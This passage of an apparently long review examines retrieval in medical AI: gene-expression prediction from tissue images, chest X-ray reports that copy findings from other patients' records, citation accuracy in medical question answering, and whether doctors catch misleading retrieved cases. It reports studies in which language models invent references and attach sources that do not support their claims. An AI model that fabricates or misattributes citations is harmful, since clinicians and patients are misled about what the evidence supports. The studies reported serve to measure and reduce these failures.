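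Stem's reported prediction is also an average. The developers generate 20 profiles for each patch and take their mean, because this gave the best correlation and squared error overall. Like BLEEP's average of neighbours, the mean need not resemble any of the profiles used to calculate it.

This makes the low RVD puzzling. If the 20 profiles for a patch differed as much as real profiles from similar tissue, averaging them would have removed much of the variance. The variance of the best possible average, as a fraction of the true variance, equals its squared correlation with the truth. At Stem's kidney correlation of 0.43, that would be about 18%, for an RVD of roughly 0.67. Stem scored 0.08, so its predictions vary about as much as the tissue does, but most of that variation doesn't match the measured variation. The 20 profiles for one patch are probably also too similar to each other, which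 weakens the claim that Stem captures the range of profiles that can fit one image.

Squared error shows the same pattern. TRIPLEX, a regression model that also looks at the surrounding tissue, had a lower squared error (1.30) than Stem on the kidney slide but a much worse RVD (0.59). Biologists may therefore need different outputs depending on whether they want the best guess for each spot or a realistic-looking tissue map. For a realistic-looking map, Stem could return single samples and BLEEP could return single neighbours.

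### Tests across tissues and patients

Later comparisons usually put generative models ahead of BLEEP, but generation is not always the reason. *Scalable Generation of Spatial Transcriptomics from Histology Images via Whole-Slide Flow Matching* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced STFlow, which generates the profiles of a whole slide together so that each spot's prediction can depend on its neighbours'. Training and test slides came from different patients. STFlow had a correlation of 0.70 on skin cancer, compared with 0.57 for BLEEP. The two were nearly equal on rectal cancer, at about 0.24, and both were close to useless on liver cancer, at 0.12 and 0.09.

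TRIPLEX, which is not a generative model, matched STFlow on skin cancer (both scored 0.70). On breast cancer it scored 0.61, against 0.59 for STFlow and 0.53 for BLEEP. Much of STFlow's advantage may therefore come from using the surrounding tissue, which a retrieval system could also do.

A plain linear model, an even simpler method, also competes well. *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?* (2026) compared models on eight organs and found average correlations of 0.645 for BLEEP, 0.698 for STFlow, 0.691 for the linear model and 0.719 for an adjusted version of it. The linear model beat BLEEP on seven of the eight organs and STFlow on five. The correlations appear to pool all genes, which makes them higher than averages of separate genes, because predicting which genes are generally active raises the score.

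Maps of individual genes don't clearly favour either approach. In *More Genes, Faster Inference* (2026), which introduces a competing model, BLEEP's maps are nearly uniform and Stem's are slightly too smooth. In the same comparison, Stem's repeated diffusion steps required more computation than BLEEP's retrieval, although Stem's developers had argued that retrieval scales badly because the search grows with the archive.

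Retrieval did better in a later benchmark, *Performance of deep learning methods for spatial gene expression prediction* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven methods on six datasets, including BLEEP's own liver slices. BLEEP had the best average rank (1.66), ahead of the regression models DeepPT (2.25) and STimage (2.62), though the differences between these three were not statistically significant. The benchmark is not independent, since Tan also helped develop STimage, but that gives no reason to suspect a bias towards BLEEP. The ranking covered only genes that the top four methods predicted best, which favours those four, and the study included no diffusion model.

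BLEEP lost its lead when the researchers gave the four best methods the same modern foundation model to process the images. All four then did about equally well on skin cancer, and BLEEP came last on breast cancer. In the breast cancer tissue, it also wrongly predicted high gene activity in fatty areas with few cells, even though it made those predictions entirely from measured values.

BLEEP's contrastive training may be part of the problem. *A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* tested whether such training helps image networks predict gene expression, using a simple linear model on top of each network. Correlations mostly fell, in one case from 0.64 to 0.52 on breast tissue. The researchers suspect that the training teaches the networks technical differences between batches of gene data, or makes them discard useful details of the image. But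 squared error in the breast tissue case improved, from 15.2 to 10.8, so whether the training helped there depends on the measure. The study didn't test averages of neighbours, so its result applies to BLEEP only indirectly.

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared eleven methods in *Benchmarking the translational potential of spatial gene expression prediction from histology*, but left out BLEEP, which they found hard to run on new data. EGNv2 was the most accurate on two lower-resolution datasets, with a correlation of 0.28. It also retrieves similar patches and their gene activity, but uses them to guide a neural network's prediction. Its output is even further from a measurement than BLEEP's, because the retrieved profiles are only part of its input.

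### Whether a clinic could use the predictions

Neither approach is accurate enough for general clinical use. In the benchmark by Xie, Tan and colleagues, the best methods had average correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 for most genes, which the team judged too low for reliable use in clinics or research. Accuracy dropped further when the training and test slides came from different laboratories, as they do when a hospital applies a published model to its own slides. This happened even when the cancer and measuring technology were the same.

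These correlations partly understate the models' accuracy, because the measurements are noisy. If half of a gene's measured variance is instrument noise, even a perfect prediction of its true activity would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measurements. Wang, Chan and colleagues point out that genes near the limit of detection are mostly noise, and that including them lowers the average. But noise can't explain why accuracy falls in a new laboratory. Some changes in gene activity also leave no visible trace in the tissue, so no archive or generator can recover them from an H&E image.

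Wang, Chan and colleagues tested a more clinical use by predicting gene activity from images of breast cancers, then using it to predict which patients would survive longer. They scored the survival predictions with the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly, where 0.5 is chance. For three types of breast cancer, the best methods scored 0.55, 0.52 and 0.58, while measured gene activity scored 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57. Predicted profiles were sometimes about as good as measured ones, but only because the measured ones were barely better than chance. Most of the models separated high-risk from low-risk patients convincingly only among the patients used to train them.

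Xie, Tan and colleagues found that models predict a gene more accurately if it is highly active, the instrument rarely misses it and its activity follows a clear spatial pattern. The four best methods all reproduced the pattern of *ERBB2*, the gene behind HER2-positive breast cancer, on example slides. The best methods also predicted 66 genes relatively well in all six datasets. A laboratory could perhaps use predictions for such genes to choose which slides to measure, since a wrong prediction would then waste an assay or miss a useful slide but would not determine a treatment.

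A user needs to know which predictions to distrust. Of the seven methods in the benchmark, only STimage was designed to report its uncertainty. BLEEP could report the spread of its 50 neighbours, and Stem that of its 20 samples, with almost no extra computation, because both already compute these values before averaging them. Either spread would still need checking against measured tissue from the hospital where doctors will use it.

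## Text written from retrieved cases

Averaging alters the numbers in a record. A language model that writes from retrieved text can break premise 4 while changing hardly a word, by moving a statement from one patient to another. Suppose a retrieved X-ray report mentions a catheter. If the system returns the report verbatim with its source, the radiologist knows that the catheter belongs to another patient. If a language model copies the sentence into a new report, it becomes a statement about the present patient, who may have no catheter. This is still a mismatch, since the sentence was true of a real record, but the new report doesn't show that the sentence came from someone else's.

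### Chest X-ray reports

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often this happens. They took 100 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one US hospital, and built an archive from 400 studies of other patients. Their generator was LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. It wrote a report for each X-ray under three conditions:

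- It received only the image.
- It also received the reports of the three archive studies with the most similar images.
- It instead received, along with the image, reports that the researchers had chosen because their findings conflicted with the X-ray's.

A program called CheXbert then extracted findings from every report, using a list of 14 conditions. The researchers counted a retrieval-induced hallucination when a finding appeared in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the radiologist's report on that X-ray. Clinical F1 measures how well the generated findings agree with the radiologist's.

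| Measure | Image only | Similar reports | Conflicting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Reports with at least eight consecutive words copied from a retrieved report | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Ordinary retrieval doubled the F1 score, but it also added a false finding from another patient to three-quarters of the reports. Both were possible because the generator found very little from the image alone and listed many more findings, some right and some wrong, when given retrieved reports. For 55 of the 100 X-rays, retrieval recovered a true finding that the image-only report had missed.

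The 0% for image-only reports is automatic, since a finding can't come from retrieved reports that the generator never received. To estimate chance overlap, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the reports the generator would have received. An unsupported finding appeared in both for 18% of the X-rays, far below 76% or 98%. The comparison probably understates chance overlap a little. Only 32% of the image-only reports had any unsupported finding, so the overlap could not have exceeded 32%, and a generator that lists more findings will match more by accident.

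The copied text is better evidence. The 95% figure counts only passages that appear word for word in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's. With similar reports, the longest copied passage was typically 17 words long, and the longest overall was 70. Many passages were specific to one patient, such as the position of a catheter, "a large thyroid goiter as seen on prior CT" and "right breast is absent", from which a doctor would conclude that the patient had had a mastectomy.

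LLaVA-1.5 therefore often repeated the words of the record without identifying whose record it was. For text, premise 4 has to cover the source label as well as the content.

### Abnormal reports for normal X-rays

In 28 of the 100 studies, the radiologist's report contained none of the listed abnormalities. For 24 of these normal X-rays, the search returned at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings, which seem to reflect anatomy and the way the image was taken more than disease, much as the tissue embeddings discussed earlier reflect the hospital.

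The make-up of the archive probably matters at least as much. If 72% of the archive was abnormal, like the test set, three reports picked at random would all be normal only 0.28³, or about 2%, of the time. The search returned three normal reports in 4 of 28 cases, or 14%, which is better than chance but still a low success rate. If the archive were 90% normal, three random reports would all be normal 73% of the time. Hospitals could therefore reduce this error considerably by changing what they store.

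The similarity score did not help predict when retrieval would cause a hallucination. It averaged 0.944 when retrieval caused one and 0.941 when it didn't. When the researchers split the X-rays into four groups, from the least to the most similar match, the rates of retrieval-induced hallucination were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. All the top scores were between 0.86 and 0.98, so nearly every archive study looked like a good match.

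Filtering by findings looked more promising. For each retrieved report, the researchers divided the number of findings it shared with the radiologist's report by the number that appeared in either, and kept the report if the result was at least 0.2. This lowered the average number of unsupported findings available for copying from 2.18 to 0.84 per X-ray. The remaining reports contained 60% of the true findings, the same as before filtering. Keeping only the most similar report left 0.99 unsupported findings and 33% of the true ones.

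However, this filter used the radiologist's report, which doesn't exist yet when a real system runs. When the researchers used the model's own image-only report instead, the share of true findings fell to 16%. A dedicated X-ray classifier might do better, but the system then needs a rough diagnosis before it can choose the evidence. The researchers did not generate new reports from the filtered evidence, so the effect on the final text is unknown.

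The 76% shouldn't be read as an error rate for current systems. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, has no special training in radiology, and missed most of the radiologists' findings under every condition. The archive held only 400 studies from 99 patients, and a larger one would contain closer matches. The test studies came from only 27 patients.

### Stronger models

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025. The models had to decide whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal, was normal or abnormal from the image and its accompanying text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time.

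Then the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were following the text. Swapping only the image barely changed their answers. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

This is a harsher test than retrieving similar cases, because the input presented the false text as the patient's own history. It was not unreasonable for a model to rely on that text, since GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the correct text alone and only 67% from the image alone.

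Irrelevant text reduced the stronger models' accuracy only slightly. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports, mostly about other body parts such as the knee or brain. With all five, accuracy dropped from 86% to 84% for GPT-5, from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5. The correct text was still in the input, which made the irrelevant reports easier to ignore.

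Better models can evidently disregard a report about a knee, but a report retrieved for its similarity is harder to disregard because it describes the same part of the body and often the same kind of patient. Neither experiment shows how a strong model treats such a report when the input clearly labels it as another patient's, though such a label might help a great deal.

Specialised systems show the same trade-off as LLaVA-1.5, on a smaller scale. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a report generator for chest X-rays and tested it on 3,858 samples from MIMIC-CXR. Adding their retrieval component to the basic model raised the share of true findings that it reported from 49.0% to 54.7%, and F1 from 0.460 to 0.477. It also raised the hallucination rate, as measured by software, from 41.5%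 to 46.0%.

Their complete system adds two components. One weighs the image and the retrieved text differently for each case. The other predicts, for every finding, whether the report should mention it and whether it is present, absent or uncertain. With both, the hallucination rate fell to 39.1% and F1 rose slightly to 0.483. So a system can keep much of the benefit of retrieval and remove the added errors, but the result depended on how the developers trained it. They trained the system both to write reports and to classify findings. The hallucination rate was 48.1% when the weights on these two goals were fixed, and reached 39.1% only when the system learned both weights during training.

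The improvement carried over only partly to another hospital. Two physicians reviewed reports on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. They found unsupported comparisons with earlier examinations in 20 of the basic model's reports and 9 of the complete system's. Unsupported statements about devices or procedures fell from 15 reports to 7. But 20 of the complete system's 22 reports still contained something incorrect or unsupported. Fan and colleagues could not confirm that the physicians did not know which system wrote each report.

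Another remedy is to retrieve less text. *AR-RRG* (2026) points out that a whole report usually covers several regions of the chest, so much of it may be unrelated to the finding that made the two images similar. A system can instead retrieve by anatomical region or return key phrases, which leaves less irrelevant text to copy.

Retrieved cases can also make a model invent less. *Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models for Medical VQA* (2025) reports a test of a general-purpose model on questions about photographs of wounds. Without examples, the model asserted infection too readily in 31 of 93 cases. With similar answered cases in its input, it did so in 6. The model was apparently biased towards infection, and the examples reduced that bias. In the chest X-ray experiment, examples from a mostly abnormal archive had the opposite effect, making the model more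 likely to report diseases that the patients didn't have.

### Captions and diagnoses for tissue images

Hoq and colleagues provide the best case for this design in pathology. Their retrieval-guided captions condense the expert captions of the three images most similar to the query image. The researchers compared each retrieval-guided caption with the query image's own expert caption by embedding both texts with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and computing the cosine similarity. They repeated this with five image encoders, the networks that compute the image embeddings for the search.

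| How the system produces the caption | Similarity to the expert caption |
|---|---|
| Retrieval with UNI2 | 0.604 |
| Retrieval with CONCH | 0.518 |
| Retrieval with PathDINO | 0.500 |
| Direct generation with MedGemma | 0.473 |
| Retrieval with KimiaNet | 0.450 |
| Retrieval with Virchow | 0.437 |

Retrieval did clearly better than direct generation with the best of the five encoders, but worse with two of the others. The archive and general method were the same each time, so access to expert captions isn't enough if the search returns the wrong ones.

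Part of UNI2's lead may come from the test design. The researchers removed only the query image from the archive, which contains repeated and nearly repeated captions because textbooks and articles often show several images of the same disease. A good encoder could therefore find another picture of the same case and return a caption almost identical to the correct one. A new hospital patient would have no other pictures in the archive to match. Removing every image from the same book or article as the query would give a fairer comparison.

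The retrieved captions also share the style of the correct answers, since both come from textbooks and articles, whereas MedGemma writes in its own style. Shared style can't be the whole explanation, because the versions with KimiaNet and Virchow had the same advantage and still scored lower than MedGemma. But the score doesn't measure whether a caption is true, so two captions that differ only in "benign" and "malignant" would probably be rated very similar, even though one of them would be dangerously wrong.

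One pathologist also reviewed 20 cases without knowing which system wrote each caption. The retrieval-guided captions kept more of the detail about cells and tissue structure, while MedGemma's were more generic and sometimes wrong about the anatomy. But when the three retrieved images showed different diseases, the language model sometimes blended them into a single description that fits no patient. In other cases, it carried over a very specific diagnosis that the query image could not justify. Hoq and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 captions had either problem.

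An older study, *Pathalign* (Ahmed, Sellergren and colleagues, 2024), compared generated text with text returned unaltered. It used two versions of a Google system, both trained on about 350,000 slides paired with the diagnostic text from pathology reports. One version compares a slide's embedding with those of 3,176 existing diagnostic texts and returns the closest text. The other passes the slide's embedding to a language model, which writes a new text.

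Two pathologists rated the texts for 115 slides without knowing where each came from. They counted a text as accurate if it had no clinically significant error or omission.

| Text | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Closest retrieved text | 73.5% |
| At least one of the three closest retrieved texts | 91.3% |
| Generated text | 78% |
| Original text from the patient's own report | 86.5% |

The generated text did slightly better than the closest retrieved text, but only by about ten ratings. The 91.3% is a top-3 accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the other figures. The archive also favoured retrieval, because it consisted of the texts for the test slides themselves and so always contained the correct text.

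The paper's examples show that both retrieved and generated texts can include details that a slide doesn't show. The generated texts sometimes named the wrong type of specimen. For one biopsy of the duodenum, the closest retrieved text specified the third part of the duodenum, which was presumably true of the patient it came from but doesn't appear in this patient's original text. The original text is not always the best answer, though. For one cervical biopsy, the original reported a low-grade lesion and the retrieved text described a high-grade one, and the reviewing pathologist agreed with the retrieved text.

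### Sources that exist and sources that are relevant

When doctors or patients ask a medical question in words, the archive usually contains guidelines, textbooks and research articles instead of individual cases. The system usually cites the passages behind its answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* warns that a list of citations can make an answer look traceable when it isn't. A cited source may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on the right topic but not support the sentence that cites it. For example, one system stated that 6% of a group of patients had a certain antibody and cited a real, relevant paper in which the figure was 4.2%.

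Models that cite from memory often cite irrelevant papers. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked models about rare neuromuscular diseases and told them to give a PubMed number for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 different numbers. About 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15% belonged to relevant ones. PubMed assigns its numbers more or less in sequence, so a made-up number usually belongs to a real paper. A reader who checks only that the paper exists will miss most of these errors.

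Retrieval makes invented sources much rarer, at least in good systems. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* tested six systems on scientific writing about eye diseases. Only OpenEvidence, a medical tool that searches the published literature, produced citations that were all accurate and complete.

But a model can still cite things it did not retrieve. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest expert evaluation of medical retrieval-augmented generation, in which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from real patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieved passages and once with 16 of them.

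With retrieval, 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers could not find 13% of these extra references for GPT-4o and 77% for Llama, often because the titles or authors were invented. That works out to about 1% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of all Llama's. An archive of real documents therefore doesn't prevent fabricated references unless the system also blocks citations to anything outside the archive, which software can easily check for.

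Irrelevant passages were a bigger problem than nonexistent ones. Only 22% of the retrieved passages contained information needed for a correct answer, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. The models also chose poorly among the passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer.

The answers were slightly worse with retrieval. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely correct fell from 68% to 62%, a loss of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell by one point from 39.5%. The differences are small, but they go against the usual assumption that retrieval improves accuracy.

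Kim and colleagues examined some of the new errors, and most began with a real passage that did not fit the question:

- GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 to be normal from memory. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case.
- Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of an illness from memory. With retrieval, they gave the length of a flu season.
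- Asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and described her.

However, GPT-4o's statements were usually correct even when the passage they cited was irrelevant (95.2%, compared with 97.1% when it was relevant). The model often seems to have generated the answer from its training and attached a source that had little to do with it. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%, so the weaker model depended more on the retrieved passages.

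Two additions helped. A second model, trained on the experts' judgements, removed irrelevant passages. The system also answered each question once from memory and used that answer as its search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy on two difficult sets of exam questions from 53% without retrieval to as much as 65%, and from 14% to 22%. GPT-4o gained 3 and 7 points on the same sets, but nothing on three others where it already scored at least 86%. A likely drawback of searching with a first answer is that a wrong one may lead the system to passages that seem to confirm it.

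Newer models make better use of imperfect evidence. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on questions about unusual patients whom the guidelines don't cover, so the archive again consists of individual cases, here published case reports. The retrieved reports were likely to lack crucial information more than half of the time. GPT-5.2 was still among the best models tested, with accuracies of up to about 82%. With five retrieved reports, it did better than specialised medical models given the correct report.

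### Whether the source supports the sentence

SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit, checked whether the web pages that models cite for medical answers support those answers. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the problem also affected models that retrieve their sources.

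Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter format, in which the model must attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. They gave 14 models the same retrieved sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. The researchers had compared this model's judgements with people's.

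| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Eleven of the 14 models gave genuine quotations for at least 90% of their claims, but their share of fully supported claims ranged from 33% to 78%. The other three, all smaller models, often left out the quotation or changed its wording.

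Most of the claims without full support had partial support. For Claude Opus 5, the quotations at least partly supported nearly 98% of the claims. A typical failure would be a sentence that names a drug, a dose and a group of patients next to a quotation that mentions only the drug. The last column shows that the guideline sections usually contained the missing support, so the models had mostly quoted too little rather than invented the rest. This is much less worrying than invention, and further searching can largely repair it. But a doctor who sees only the original quotation can't tell which parts of the sentence it covers.

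The quotations satisfy premise 4, which a program can verify letter by letter, but the sentences around them don't because a model wrote them. Quoting therefore leaves the reader to check only whether each quotation supports the claim based on it.

Citing real papers can make generated text seem better supported than it is. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues built a system called HEG-TKG that answers from a network of facts, each linked to a paper. All 203 papers it cited were real and in the right field. The researchers report 99% agreement between claims and sources in a sample of 200, but they counted a claim as agreeing if the cited paper's abstract did not contradict it. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims. For another 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but did not state the claim, although the full paper might have.

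They also gave the same language model much of the same source material as plain passages, and it produced no traceable citations. They conclude that traceability requires a network of linked facts. A simpler explanation is that the plain passages came without PubMed numbers, so the model had nothing to cite. Storing an identifier with every passage would be a much easier fix, but they did not test it.

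Checking an answer claim by claim could catch unsupported sentences before anyone reads them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* develops such a method, which splits a long answer into individual facts and traces, checks and corrects each one. The checker needs the source text. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues found that language models asked to judge citations without outside evidence accepted fabricated ones.

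## Whether people catch the errors

A retrieval system that returns the wrong record does little harm if the user notices the error and ignores the record. Premise 5 of the argument for retrieval assumes that the user can do this. To catch an error, a user has to see the evidence, judge whether it fits the case, and notice when something important is missing.

When a search returns a tumour patch for a benign biopsy, the pathologist can examine the original patch because it is returned verbatim. But they still have to recognise that it doesn't fit, and they can't tell from the screen that the archive also held a closely matching benign patch that the search ranked too low to display.

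Several studies have given doctors similar past cases and measured whether their diagnoses improved. Most found a benefit, but the largest did not.

### Similar images of skin lesions

In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries to sort images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. More than half of the participants were board-certified dermatologists. Participants diagnosed each image first without help and then with one type of support. The three types of AI support all used the same neural network, so comparing them shows how much the presentation matters.

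Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, but it didn't improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses. The images also took longer to use, averaging 16.5 seconds compared with 4.6 for the probabilities. Participants enlarged few of the images, and fewer still as the test went on.

The layout may explain much of this. The system always displayed the four most similar images for each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all, so the number of images did not show which diagnosis the network ranked highest. Participants had to infer that by comparing the images with the lesion. The task therefore depended almost entirely on judging how well the images matched, and on average participants did no better with them. Tschandl and colleagues note that another form of image retrieval might still help.

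### Similar scans and slides

Retrieval helped radiologists with tumours and other lesions of the eye and eye socket, which are rare and hard to diagnose. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, tested a search tool with 36 radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The tool displays past cases with confirmed diagnoses, sorted by similarity to the current case. Each radiologist diagnosed eight MRI cases, four with the tool and four without. Half of them used the tool for the first four cases, and the other half used it for the last four. All of them could use Google and radiology reference sites throughout. Accuracy was 63% without the tool and 74% with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Reading times were almost the same.

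The paper also reports a larger gain, from 56% in readings where radiologists used only ordinary references to 71% where they used only the search tool. That comparison is less fair because the 56% excludes readings done without any reference, which were often easy. Without the tool, radiologists used no reference in 30% of readings, mainly when they recognised the disease at once, and they were right in about 80% of these. With the tool available, they went without references in only 8% of readings, so the 71% probably includes many easy ones.

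The skin and eye studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Most people who took part in the skin study probably knew what the seven types of lesion look like, whereas 28 of the 36 radiologists had little or no experience with scans of the eye socket. Past cases may help most when the reader has seen few similar ones. Sorting the results by similarity also gave the radiologists a hint about the likely diagnosis, but the layout in the skin study gave no such hint. The radiologists' archive covered every disease in the test, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with a disease missing from the archive.

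Several smaller studies concern interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Choe, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis*, asked eight readers to assign 80 chest CT scans to one of four diseases. Two weeks later, the readers repeated the task while also seeing the three most similar scans and their diagnoses, and all eight improved. Because every reader had retrieval only in the second session, practice or memory of the scans could account for part of the gain.

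*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* reports a gain of similar size for radiologists in training, but the gain was not statistically significant. The paper also cites an earlier study in which students improved from 30% to 85% and residents from 61% to 93%. Health Imaging's *Content-based AI system decreases read times by 31% while increasing accuracy* describes another study of lung scans, in which retrieval saved time and accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points. In pathology, Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested their slide search system, PathSearch, with four readers.

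| Study | Images | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | Lung CT | 46% | 61% |
| Rumberger and colleagues | MRI of the eye and eye socket | 63% | 74% |
| *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* | Lung CT | 36% | 54% (not significant) |
| Study described by Health Imaging | Lung CT | 35% | 42% |
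| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Tissue slides | 68% | 86% |

### What an average gain can hide

These gains are good evidence that similar cases can help doctors, but weak evidence for premise 5, because average accuracy can rise even if readers rarely catch a bad match.

Suppose readers are right 60% of the time without help, and the retrieved cases point to the right diagnosis for 80% of patients. Good matches raise the readers' accuracy to 90%, but misleading matches lower it to 20%. Overall accuracy is then

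0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

Retrieval raised overall accuracy by 16 points, but it cut accuracy from 60% to 20% for the one patient in five whose matches were misleading. If the readers had recognised and ignored every misleading match, accuracy would have stayed at 60% for those patients and reached 84% overall instead of 76%. Testing premise 5 therefore requires separate results for good and bad matches.

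Rumberger and colleagues' case-by-case results come closest to showing whether people catch the errors. Accuracy was higher with the tool for 21 of the 48 cases, the same for 18 and lower for 9. In three cases, two of the three radiologists without the tool were right, while all three with it were wrong. With so few readings per case, chance could explain some of these drops, but we would also expect them if a convincing wrong match sometimes led a radiologist to abandon the right answer.

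Radiologists also checked other sources less often when they had the tool. They consulted a website or another ordinary reference in about 22% of readings with it, compared with 70% without it. When they used both the tool and another reference, they were right in 25 of 30 readings. That result is hard to interpret because they chose when to use both, but checking a match against an independent source still seems sensible.

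Agreement between readers is even harder to interpret than accuracy. Studies often measure it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With retrieval, kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.47 in the study by Choe and colleagues and from 0.33 to 0.63 in the one by Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Readers agree more when more of them are right, but also when they all follow the same misleading case. A hospital that treats agreement between two doctors as a safeguard should therefore check whether both saw the same search results.

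Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of errors using probabilities instead of images. For some lesions, they altered the network's output so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Among 155 participants, the normal output produced a median gain in accuracy of 9.5%, while the faulty output produced a median loss of 6.3%. Every experience group, including the experts, was susceptible. Confidence offered some protection in the main study, where participants changed their first diagnosis 15% of the time when they were confident in it and 38% when they were not.

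Misleading images might do less damage than misleading probabilities, because a doctor can compare an image with the lesion. They might also do more, because a mismatched image is real and has no visible flaws. The faulty-output test included no retrieved images, so it doesn't show which is true.

### Searching until the images agree

A user who suspects a bad match can also change the search. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built an image search system for pathologists called SMILY, which offers three ways to do this:

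- The pathologist can select part of the image, such as one gland, and search with that part only.
- The pathologist can pick a few of the results and ask for more like them.
- The pathologist can move a slider to see more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

The slider shifts the query's embedding along a direction *v*, in which embeddings move as glands become more fused. The software learns *v* from images that pathologists have labelled as showing fused glands or not. About 20 labelled images give nearly the same direction as the full set. With the slider at 0.5, the system searches for the nearest neighbours of *q* + 0.5*v*, where *q* is the query's embedding.

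Twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed, using SMILY for three and a plain ranked list of similar images for the other three. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). But their diagnoses with SMILY were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.55). Doctors can therefore come to trust a system more without a measurable improvement in their diagnoses. The study was too small to detect a modest difference in accuracy, and it doesn't show whether retrieval itself helped, because both versions used it.

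The tools gave pathologists a way to investigate odd results. One was puzzled that the search kept returning a precancerous condition, and said "Now I'm questioning myself". An unexpected result may mean that the search has failed or that the pathologist has missed something. Some pathologists removed the part of the image they suspected of causing the match and searched again. If the odd results disappear, that part probably caused them, and the pathologist can then decide whether that part matters for the diagnosis.

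The same tools can also mislead pathologists. When a pathologist picks example results, SMILY searches with the average of their embeddings and no longer uses the original image. If a pathologist suspects a grade 4 cancer and picks three grade 4 images, the next search will tend to return more grade 4 images, whatever the patient's tissue looks like. Some pathologists felt reassured as more and more images from the category they expected appeared, but this agreement can reflect their own choices more than the patient's tissue. Cai and colleagues found no sign that SMILY made decisions worse, but they warn about this kind of confirmation bias.

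### Opening the sources

A retrieved image is already on the screen, but to check a citation, the reader usually has to open a document and find the relevant passage. Zhang and colleagues point out that citations in clinical answers often lead to long texts that a busy clinician can't check efficiently, so they tested word-for-word quotations.

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues estimate that checking a reference that gives only an author and a year takes 2 to 5 minutes. The reader has to find the paper, rule out others that match, and verify that it supports the claim. In the medical evaluation by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o cited an average of 4.4 passages per answer, so checking one answer at that rate would take about 9 to 22 minutes. Direct links would shorten this, but a doctor who had to read every source would still save little time by using the system.

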